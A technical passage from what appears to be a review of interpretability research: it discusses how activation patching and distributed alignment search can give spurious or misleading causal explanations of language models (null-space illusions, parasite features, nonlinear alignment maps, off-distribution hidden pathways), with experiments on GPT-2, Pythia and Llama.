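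They used DAS to find one direction among the 3,072 hidden neurons of that block, and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A reduction of 100% means the two names score equally on average. The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences.

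| What the patch copies | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction outside the null space | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The part in the null space | 0% | 13.9% |

The block's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within that space affect nothing later. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so for patches there, Makelov and colleagues used directions that don't affect three name-copying heads.

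Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction in the block removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself. The two parts of the direction had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), close to the equal mixture in the example. The null-space part also distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the other part. In the residual stream, by contrast, the DAS direction did not depend on its null-space part, and patching the whole residual stream also worked.

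Makelov and colleagues then replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A block with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what a block has learned.

They argue that these directions should be common. If two components communicate through the residual stream, any feed-forward block between them also receives the signal. The block maps its input to a hidden layer four times as wide, where the signal usually remains readable even if the block doesn't use it. Its output matrix can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. The block therefore has both directions needed for a spurious patch, one that carries the signal and one that affects the later component.

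The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained a direction for each of 40 pairs of facts so that a patch would, for example, make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part of each direction or patched the whole block.

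This result may also explain a puzzle about editing facts in a model's weights. A patch along v adds c·v to the block's hidden activation u, where c is the difference between the source and base along v. The block's output therefore changes by c·W·v, where W is its output matrix. One can get the same change by replacing W with

W + (c·W·v)·kᵀ, where k·u = 1

This is a rank-one edit, the kind that a well-known fact-editing method makes. If a patch can change a fact in a block that does not store it, an edit to the block's weights can change it too. Other researchers had found that editing a fact works even in layers that do not seem to store it.

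### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful description of a feature may well include null directions. Earlier layers determine how activations vary with the input, and this variation can occur along directions that later layers don't use.

Wu and colleagues use the three-neuron network to argue that removing the null-space part is a bad test. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the one that carries the signal. Without its null-space part, it becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 should change the output from 1 to 5, but they calculate that patching along the remaining part changes it only to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

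However, the figure of 1.8 comes from using a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that assumes a length of 1. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the vector in their experiments. With rescaling, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the right direction passes the test. The spurious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its component outside the null space points along (0, 2, 1) too. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in this network.

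Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network. A rotation of its three coordinates can put the spurious direction in the place of the third neuron, whose original direction then becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The same kind of rotation in GPT-2 would require treating the feed-forward block's neurons and the residual stream as a single component. Whether the patch is spurious therefore depends partly on whether blocks and attention heads are the right units for describing the model.

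Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. The patch on the feed-forward block made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction in preference without changing any answer. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference, with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% reduction would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1, a real shift but usually too small to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several normally contribute to the same signal.

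The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that produced one particular answer. Such a direction probably would not work for other facts. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the original paper's conference version, which says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

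These objections do not affect the comparison with the whole block. If copying everything in the block does not move the answer towards the other name, the block's ordinary variation does not explain why the model chooses one name over the other. Intervening on the trained direction shows what the block can do, but it is not evidence of the block's role in the natural mechanism.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general explanation of how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the two-neuron example, the two diagonal patches change b by +1 and −1, which add up to zero. If effects added exactly in GPT-2, patching everything in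 the feed-forward block outside the DAS direction would have an effect of about −55%.

By this standard, the residual-stream direction's effect is exaggerated too, since patching it gives 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the full activation. A direction can therefore still be useful when patching it has a larger effect than patching the full activation. The feed-forward result is more worrying because patching that block's full activation does not shift the output the intended way.

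Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how DAS is trained. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the patch's effect grows, even past the effect of changing the whole input. At the last activation before the output, patches trained with cross-entropy overshot that effect by a wide margin. Training DAS to match that effect instead removed most of the excess. They found this in 14 models.

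Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything the model computes at a token has to pass through. This avoids the problem with feed-forward blocks but doesn't remove the risk. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most places they tested in the residual stream, including some where whole-activation patching had no significant effect.

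Another approach does not train on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for subspaces with as little mutual information between them as possible. In the two-neuron example, the two diagonal coordinates always have the same value on ordinary inputs, so each determines the other. The method would instead select the original axes, where b is constant and the mutual information is zero.

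### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem does not require a null space. Its example is an imaginary language model that uses English grammar correctly, with a neuron added to one layer. The new neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. It has no connections to anything later, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number can make the subject's gender determine whether the verb is singular or plural, a rule that exists neither in English nor in the model.

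They define two kinds of direction:

- **Discriminative:** the activation's coordinate along this direction d is above a threshold δ for every input with some property, and below −δ for every input without it.
- **Steering:** the output takes one form whenever the coordinate along this direction u is above a threshold τ, and another whenever it is below −τ.

A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally independent in the model. Unlike a disconnected direction, the discriminative direction may carry a feature that the model uses for something else. The steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs, as the direction for verb number would be.

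This difference matters for detecting spurious patches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates harmless off-distribution activations, which differ only in null directions, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Sutter and colleagues regard parasite features as pernicious, but a check for unusual activations could miss such a patch because the patched activation may resemble one that the model produces for other sentences.

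Their main theorem concerns invertible linear maps. When one patches a single coordinate of such a map, the base activation h becomes

h + (r·(s − h))·w

where s is the source activation, r reads the coordinate and w writes it back. The only constraint on the two vectors is r·w = 1. A rotation forces them to be equal, but other linear maps can read along one direction and write along another. The theorem has three assumptions:

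1. A steering direction u exists, with threshold τ.
2. A discriminative direction d exists, with threshold δ.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + τ)/(2δ).

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between the threshold τ and the absolute value of any ordinary activation's coordinate along u. "Max" is the largest such absolute value, and "spread" is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same class.

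To prove the theorem, Sutter and colleagues read along d and write along a mixture of d and u:

r = d, w = (1 − λρ)·d + λ·u

where ρ = d·u. This gives r·w = 1 for any λ. The patch then moves the activation along u by κ times the difference between source and base along d, where κ = ρ + λ(1 − ρ²). By choosing λ, one can give κ any value.

If the source and base belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2δ along d. The movement must then carry the activation past the steering threshold from any starting point, which it does if 2δκ is at least max + τ. If they belong to the same class, the movement must not carry the activation across the threshold, so spread·κ must be smaller than the gap. The third assumption guarantees that some κ satisfies both conditions.

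For example, suppose a lies between 0.95 and 1.05 for one class and between −1.05 and −0.95 for the other, b stays within 0.2 of zero, and the output changes when b passes 1 or −1. With δ = 0.9, any κ between about 0.67 and 8 works. If κ = 1, a patch between classes moves b by at least 1.9, and a patch within a class moves it by at most 0.1. A 45° rotation moves b by about half the difference in a, so |b| ends up between 0.75 and 1.25 and often doesn't reach 1. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but the classes have to be further apart because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

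Besides the three assumptions, the theorem requires that the network already give the algorithm's answers without any patching. Otherwise the network cannot match the algorithm, because patching an input into itself changes nothing. A model that adds correctly meets this condition, but a model that uses English correctly does not when the algorithm gives feminine subjects plural verbs, so the theorem does not strictly cover that case.

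### From gender to verb number

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B. All the subjects were singular, as in "The woman next to the counter", and the rule called for a plural verb if the subject was feminine. They patched the residual stream at the subject's last token and measured how much the odds shifted towards the verb the rule predicted. Patches between two subjects of the same gender were supposed to change nothing.

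They compared ordinary rotations with a slightly richer map, which they call rotation+linear. It rotates the activation, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then patches one of those coordinates. Reading and writing can therefore use different directions, but both must lie in the same plane. With this map, they found a strong connection between gender and verb number in many layers of Pythia. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

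They repeated the test on two other models. The table gives the average shift in log-odds at the best layer, with the corresponding change in odds in brackets.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation+linear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 (13 times) | 2.46 (12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (8 times) | 2.83 (17 times) |

In GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary rotation did just as well as the richer map. A researcher using standard DAS would therefore have concluded that gender controls verb number in this model. Sutter and colleagues do not know whether the rotation found parasite features or something else explains the result.

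Another experiment used patches to make the topic of a sentence control the sentiment Llama 3.1 8B assigned to it. Patching from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" was supposed to make "negative" more likely, although both sentences are positive. On sentences with new words, patches between food and entertainment made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. Patches between two sentences on the same topic also had an effect, so the effect was not specific to changes of topic.

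### Carrying the one

Carrying the one in addition is a more serious case than the gender rule, which nobody would propose as an account of how a language model works. Researchers had suggested the carry as a variable that models might use. If a model is adding 27 and 64, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations did not reliably find the carry variable. In the competition described earlier, DAS reached only 65%, while the rotation+linear map did much better. One could take this as evidence that Llama encodes the carry in a form slightly too complicated for a rotation.

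Sutter and colleagues tested this interpretation by training the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The patches succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Adding 7 plays no part in carrying the one, so these features must be spurious. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the version with 10 is genuine, though this doesn't prove that it is spurious.

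They also removed the learned plane from layer 20, where the map worked best. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needs this plane to add. As with other ablations, later layers may have compensated, so the result doesn't show that the model never uses the plane. Llama may also represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly.

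Whether the feature is a parasite also depends on what "causally independent" means, which Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. They suggest two conditions, either of which should usually be enough for independence: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or moving along one doesn't affect how the model responds to the other. Carrying the one and adding ten are related by the rules of arithmetic, so the first condition can't settle this case, and the evidence has to come from inside the model.

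### Where the activations lie in the plane

To get that evidence, Sutter and colleagues mapped how the model responds across the learned plane. They moved the activations of randomly chosen prompts to points spread evenly over the plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. They then marked where ordinary activations lie. They call this map an intervention landscape.

The landscapes for the gender rule and the carry looked alike. Ordinary activations formed two separate groups along one diagonal, both in a region where the output did not change. The regions where it did change lay on either side, along the other diagonal. So the direction that distinguished the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

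The control used the same kind of map, trained on a genuine rule in which the number of the subject determines the number of the verb. At the best layer of Pythia, the log-odds shifted by 4.3 on average, or a factor of about 74 in the odds. Singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively, so the discriminative and steering directions could coincide.

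Sutter and colleagues take the right angle between the two directions as a sign that they are unrelated, although their definition does not require a right angle. The control supports this interpretation, but it is a single example, and the angle is a weak test of whether two directions are related.

First, the angle depends on the coordinates. In the two-neuron example, a and b are at right angles. Suppose we add the second number to the first and let the next layer undo the change, as in the first section. The ordinary activations are still (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because b is zero. But reading a now requires the vector (1, −1), while reading b still requires (0, 1), and these are 135° apart. The network still computes the same thing, so the change in angle doesn't make the spurious connection any more genuine.

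The direction that distinguishes the inputs can be perpendicular to the one that controls the output even when the feature is genuine. Suppose a network represents a property as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and its output depends on the sign of the second coordinate. That coordinate also carries the property on ordinary inputs, so the feature along (0, 1) is genuine. But (1, 0) distinguishes the inputs just as well and is perpendicular to (0, 1). A researcher who chose (1, 0) as the discriminative direction would wrongly suspect that the patch joined two unrelated directions. A near-right angle is also weak evidence in a large activation space, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

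The position of the ordinary activations is better evidence, because choosing different coordinates doesn't move a point from one output region to another. In the carry example, both groups of activations lie where the answer stays 91. Copying both coordinates of the plane from a prompt without a carry should therefore leave the answer at 91, although copying only one changes it to 81. In the genuine case, copying both coordinates should change the verb. This is the same comparison as the one between patching one direction and patching the whole feed-forward block in GPT-2.

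The comparison can still mislead if a plane contains two pathways that the model uses and that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues note that their own result can be described this way, since the two diagonal patches have equal and opposite effects. They consider it implausible that the model would use such a pair in nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components, particularly as they found a similar direction in a block with random weights.

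## Matching untrained networks to any algorithm

The spurious patches in the previous section all came from linear maps, and nonlinear maps can be much more misleading. Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its task. They also trained nonlinear maps that made untrained language models appear to implement an algorithm for a task those models can't do.

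### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers every patch whose values the network can compute from some input, including patches on several variables at once. Some alignment map makes all of these patches give the outputs that the algorithm predicts, provided that:

1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts and digital images.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
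3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the later layers choose it without a tie.
4. The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Such a transformer gives different inputs different activations, even though a ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero and could merge two inputs. The proof concerns the combined activations of all tokens in a layer, and Sutter and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for a single token. The third assumption can fail because some language models have words they can never rank first, though this seems to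 be rare. Untrained networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments on them.

### A map that contains the answers

The AND network from the first section shows how the proof works. Its two neurons add up to 1.28p + 0.60q, and it outputs "true" when this sum exceeds 1.8. A different algorithm first computes a variable V, which is 1 if p and q differ and 0 if they match, and then outputs "true" if p is 1 and V is 0. This algorithm always gives the right answer, although the network only compares a weighted sum with a threshold and does not use V.

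To match the two anyway, we number the four inputs and give the activation of input k the new coordinates (k, k).

| Input (p, q) | Activation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) |

Either coordinate alone now identifies the input and therefore determines V. We use the first to represent V and keep the second as a spare.

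Patching V from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 0) gives the coordinates (1, 3). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activation they stand for. In the algorithm, V changes from 1 to 0 while p stays at 1, so the output should become "true". We therefore let (1, 3) stand for the activation (2, 2), whose sum of 4 is above 1.8. We do the same for the other eleven pairs of different inputs, choosing a new activation each time so that the map stays invertible. The remaining four patches copy an input into itself and change nothing, so the network must already give the right answers.

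All sixteen patches now succeed. No rotation could achieve this, because patching one rotated coordinate from (0, 0) into (1, 0) can raise the sum to at most 1.35.

With infinitely many inputs, the map needs infinitely many unused activations. If one activation makes the network choose an answer without a tie, all activations close enough to it produce the same answer, because the output changes continuously. The patches are countable, and even a small region contains uncountably many points, so every patch can have its own activation. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare neurons to preserve the information that later variables need.

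The resulting map is a lookup table. Filling it in requires running the algorithm on every pair of inputs and picking an activation that produces each answer. The map doesn't have to be continuous, so it can assign distant coordinates to nearly identical activations. In the AND network, V has a location only because the map assigns it one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions does not settle where a network represents a variable.

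### Networks that compare pairs of objects

The proof doesn't show that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues investigated this on the task in which a network judges whether (w = x) = (y = z). Each object is a list of four random numbers, and the network has three layers of 16 neurons. They tested three algorithms. The first computes both equalities, the second computes only w = x as a separate step, and the third only copies w before computing the answer. At each layer, they compared the three kinds of alignment map from the first section: the identity map, with a search to pick neurons for each variable; orthogonal maps, which are the rotations of DAS, possibly with a reflection; and a nonlinear map, here a reversible network with ten layers.

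Whole neurons generally gave the worst results. For the two algorithms with equalities, the accuracy of orthogonal maps fell substantially in the third layer. Someone who used only these maps might conclude that the network holds the equalities in its early layers and has combined them by the third. With the reversible network, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so it did not indicate which layers hold the equalities.

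The most flexible maps also scored above 80% on the first layer of networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. These networks haven't learned to compare anything, but their activations still contain the objects, and the map can learn to compare them. The third-layer result therefore doesn't establish that the layer encodes the equalities nonlinearly.

The algorithm that copies w stayed near 50% with all three maps, although the theorem seems to guarantee a perfect match. The network still had the information, since no two inputs had the same activation in any of ten samples of 1.28 million inputs. But some activations were very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two activations was about 0.0003 when the inputs agreed on both equalities, and 0.015 when they disagreed on at least one.

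Patching w also requires much more of the map than patching the equality w = x. The new w comes from the source input and x from the base input, so the map must determine whether two objects from different inputs are identical. To patch the equality, the map needs only one yes-or-no value from each input.

When Sutter and colleagues trained the reversible network on only 1,000 examples, it got over 99% of them right. With 1.28 million examples, it did not exceed 55% even on those examples. They conclude that it probably lacks the capacity for such a complicated function. The low score is therefore a limitation of the reversible network, and we can't infer from it that the network being studied doesn't encode w.

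### Two algorithms for the same task

In these experiments, nobody knew which algorithm the network really used. Sutter and colleagues also built networks where they did know. The task was to compute

(a and b) or (b and c)

where a, b and c are equalities between three pairs of objects. A second algorithm, b and (a or c), always gives the same answer. They trained some networks so that patching fixed groups of neurons in the second layer had the effects predicted by the first algorithm, and others so that it had the effects predicted by the second. They then froze the networks and searched for both algorithms in that layer.

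| Algorithm built into the network | Alignment map | Accuracy for that algorithm | Accuracy for the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Orthogonal | about 100% | about 75% |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Reversible network | about 100% | nearly the same |
| b and (a or c) | Orthogonal | about 100% | about 65% |
| b and (a or c) | Reversible network | about 100% | about 100% |

The two algorithms give the same answers, but they need different information. "a and b" and "b and c" are both false when only b is true, and also when all three equalities are false. A network that kept only these two values couldn't tell the cases apart, so it couldn't respond correctly to a patch that makes "a or c" true, because the right answer then depends on b. The reversible map must have used other information about the input.

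The orthogonal maps identified the right algorithm both times, but training had forced each variable into its own group of neurons, where even an identity map can find it. The result therefore doesn't show that linear maps would identify the right algorithm in a network that had developed its own encoding.

### Language models that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues next tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task from the previous section, where the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the pair. They patched half the coordinates at the middle layer and compared the scores of the two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

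After training, the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million could not. None of the models could do it before training, yet interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for all of them when the map was a reversible network. After training, accuracy was lower in the two smaller models, perhaps because their activations had come to point in similar directions, which makes inputs harder for the map to distinguish.

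A score of 100% means that patching made the untrained models better at the task. When the source and base have their names in the same order, the patch should leave the correct answer unchanged, so the patched model has to output the right name even if the unpatched model does not. This is possible because mixing two sentences' activations nearly always gives an activation that neither sentence produces. During training, the map learns to send each mixture to an activation for which the model's later layers happen to output the right name. The map therefore solves the task, and the later layers only turn its solution into a word.

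Sutter and colleagues compared maps of different complexity as the 410-million-parameter model trained. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

| Map | Accuracy during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Became perfect as training advanced |
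| Orthogonal | Rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, and approached 100% only at the end |

As the model learned, simpler maps became sufficient. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them inclined to think the encoding here is linear, but that they can't formally justify that view. The orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

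A failure to find a map is also hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the model, one model never learned the task. Another learned it, but even a nonlinear map could not match it to the algorithm. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough, because maps often made no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly.

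### The dilemma and its precedents

Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss features such as the onion code of the small recurrent networks. Allowing any invertible map lets them find such features, but they can also find algorithms that the network doesn't use. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how much extra accuracy would justify a more complicated map. The experiments in *Parasite Features* show that linear maps can also find spurious features, though more expressive maps increase the risk.

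Researchers had already debated this problem for probes. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property of the input from that activation. Sutter and colleagues recount that some researchers controlled for how much a probe can memorise, while others measured how accuracy rises with the probe's complexity, or judged probes by how compactly they could describe the labels. Researchers never agreed on one solution.

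Interventions are meant to test whether a network uses the information in its activations, but the test is unreliable when the alignment map is too powerful. Unlike a probe, which only reads an activation, the map also determines which activation the later layers receive. It can therefore compute the feature itself and then supply an activation that produces the predicted output.

Philosophers of mind have debated a similar problem since at least the 1980s. On a naive view, a physical system implements a program if one can match its sequence of states to the program's. A rock passes through slightly different states as it warms and cools. One can label the first with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on, and conclude that the rock implements the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace arguments of this kind to Hilary Putnam and John Searle.

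David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. The system must have parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. The rock fails this test because changing one of its labelled states wouldn't have the effect the program specifies.

Causal abstraction has requirements of this kind, so Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument. Here the predicted effects do occur. But the theorem is narrower in that it applies only to a network that already gives the right answer to every input. It therefore matches the network to every algorithm for its own task, not to every computation.

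### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's result and define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps, which may be unrestricted. In their view, a causal explanation should show how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. An unrestricted map does both, and it lets a researcher change one variable without changing the others. They consider requiring maps to be "natural", or requiring a separate account of what internal states represent, but point out that neither requirement follows from this view of explanation.

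They illustrate the cost of this permissive definition with a small circuit for the same equality task. The circuit computes two values directly from the four objects:

- D₁ is 1 if w = x, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ is the final answer.

The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise. B₂ is then 1 exactly when y = z, and the output is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ agree. In these coordinates, the circuit appears to compute the two equalities and then compare them.

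Suppose both equalities hold, so all four values are 1. If we set B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 1, D₁ becomes 0, and D₂ must also become 0 to match D₁. The output changes as the algorithm predicts, but only because the edit has rewritten the final answer.

Many people would deny that this circuit uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute that reaction to our standards for good explanations. They argue that researchers almost always want to explain more than a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Usually, researchers want to know what a system will do with untried inputs, how further training will change it, or how it will handle a task with vague limits.

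For example, suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect them to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If they fail, they probably had no general idea of sameness. An algorithm explains the child's success to the extent that it supports such predictions.

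Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest reading the theorem positively, as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm for its task. But the method requires already knowing the right output for every patch, and someone who knew that could set the output directly.

### Can new inputs replace the linearity assumption?

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only that a map exists. A lookup table is an extreme case of overfitting, and a map learned from some inputs may not work on others. One might therefore hope to allow nonlinear maps and reject those that fail on new data.

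In the main experiment on the name task, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with completely different names in the test sentences. Even complex maps then failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100% and the orthogonal map did fairly well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, without assuming linearity.

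The equality experiments show the limits of this test. Their objects are lists of random numbers, so almost every object in the test data was new, but the maps scored above 80% on random networks. The difference probably lies in the inputs. In an untrained language model, each name has an arbitrary vector, and learning to recognise some names doesn't help with others. Lists of numbers follow a common format, so a map can learn a general rule for comparing them even if the network has learned none. A map can generalise because of regularities in the data, regardless of what the network does with them.

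Testing on new inputs also didn't distinguish between the two algorithms for computing (a and b) or (b and c). The reversible maps matched both, although Sutter and colleagues had built only one into each network. They did not report a similar test in Pythia with a rival algorithm and new names, so we don't know whether the trained model's perfect score is specific to the algorithm they proposed.

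Reversible networks with several layers learned nearly perfect maps for two of the three equality algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even these networks could not learn the maps that the theorem promises, but that describes only the third algorithm, which copies w. The failure therefore doesn't show that the problem has little practical importance.

Their requirement that an explanation predict new behaviour doesn't refer to linearity, so it could in principle replace the linearity assumption. But the two algorithms give the same answer on every input, so telling them apart would require looking at the network's mistakes. Suppose a, b and c are all true, and the network wrongly treats b as false in one place. If it computes (a and b) or (b and c), the other half of the formula still gives the right answer, but if it computes b and (a or c), the answer is wrong. The networks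 in this experiment were more than 99.9% accurate, so they made few mistakes to study, but noisy inputs or further training might produce more.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite one study in which locating an algorithm's variables helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as giving a price in a different currency. The study supports the link between causal variables and prediction, but it used only linear maps, so it doesn't show whether a variable found with a nonlinear map would help predict behaviour.

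## Hidden pathways planted in language models

The nonlinear maps in the previous section succeeded by giving a network's later layers activations that no ordinary input produces. Ordinary patches often do this too, and it doesn't always spoil the experiment. But it is hard to tell when a patch gives the expected answer through a computation that the network never carries out by itself. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this testable by giving language models extra pathways that stay inactive on every test prompt.

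### Why patched activations are often off-distribution

In the first section, patching one coordinate moved an activation off the circle of ordinary activations. Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such patches must sometimes produce off-distribution activations even if ordinary activations fill a whole disc. In a disc of radius 5, for example, combining the first coordinate of (5, 0) with the second of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is 7.1 from the centre.

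They also prove that if no patch can leave a set of activations, the set must contain every combination of its coordinate values, because patching in one coordinate at a time can build any of them. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

Patching can push activations off-distribution even when features are linearly encoded. Two features may each have their own direction, but if high values of one never occur with low values of the other, patching one can create a combination that the network never produces. This also applies to patches in the rotated coordinates of DAS.

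The proof doesn't show how often patches leave the distribution in practice, so Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of edited activations. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two class averages, in every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They also tested 2,000 activations that a sparse autoencoder reconstructed at layer 25 of the same model, and 1,000 activations from a version of DAS in a different model, with 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. In all three cases, the edited activations were further from ordinary activations than a second set of ordinary activations was. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid.

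### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues classify a divergence as harmless or pernicious depending on what a researcher wants to claim. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one coordinate, while its size varies with some other feature. Changing the coordinate from 3 to 1 may produce a combination of size and feature that never otherwise occurs, but the output stays the same. This divergence is harmless to many claims, though it could still matter to a claim about how a particular later layer works.

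A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Their example of pernicious divergence is a small network that receives four numbers and computes three hidden units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary activations, and the A average minus the B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the B activations should turn them into A activations.

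| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0) works only through u₃, which is zero on every ordinary activation. Someone who looked only at the answers would not notice this difference.

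One possible safeguard is to move the edited activation to the nearest point between the ordinary A activations. Grant and colleagues point out that this switches u₃ off and changes the answer back to B, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. However, the nearest point to both edited activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero. The safeguard therefore also reverses the edit that produced (0, 0, 1, 1), although that edit never used u₃. The network answers B at the average of its two A activations, so a point between ordinary activations does not necessarily behave like an ordinary activation.

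A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a context value. At a context value of 0.9, which is too low to produce C on ordinary inputs, the edited activation produces C instead of A. They recommend testing interventions in many contexts, since testing every context is infeasible.

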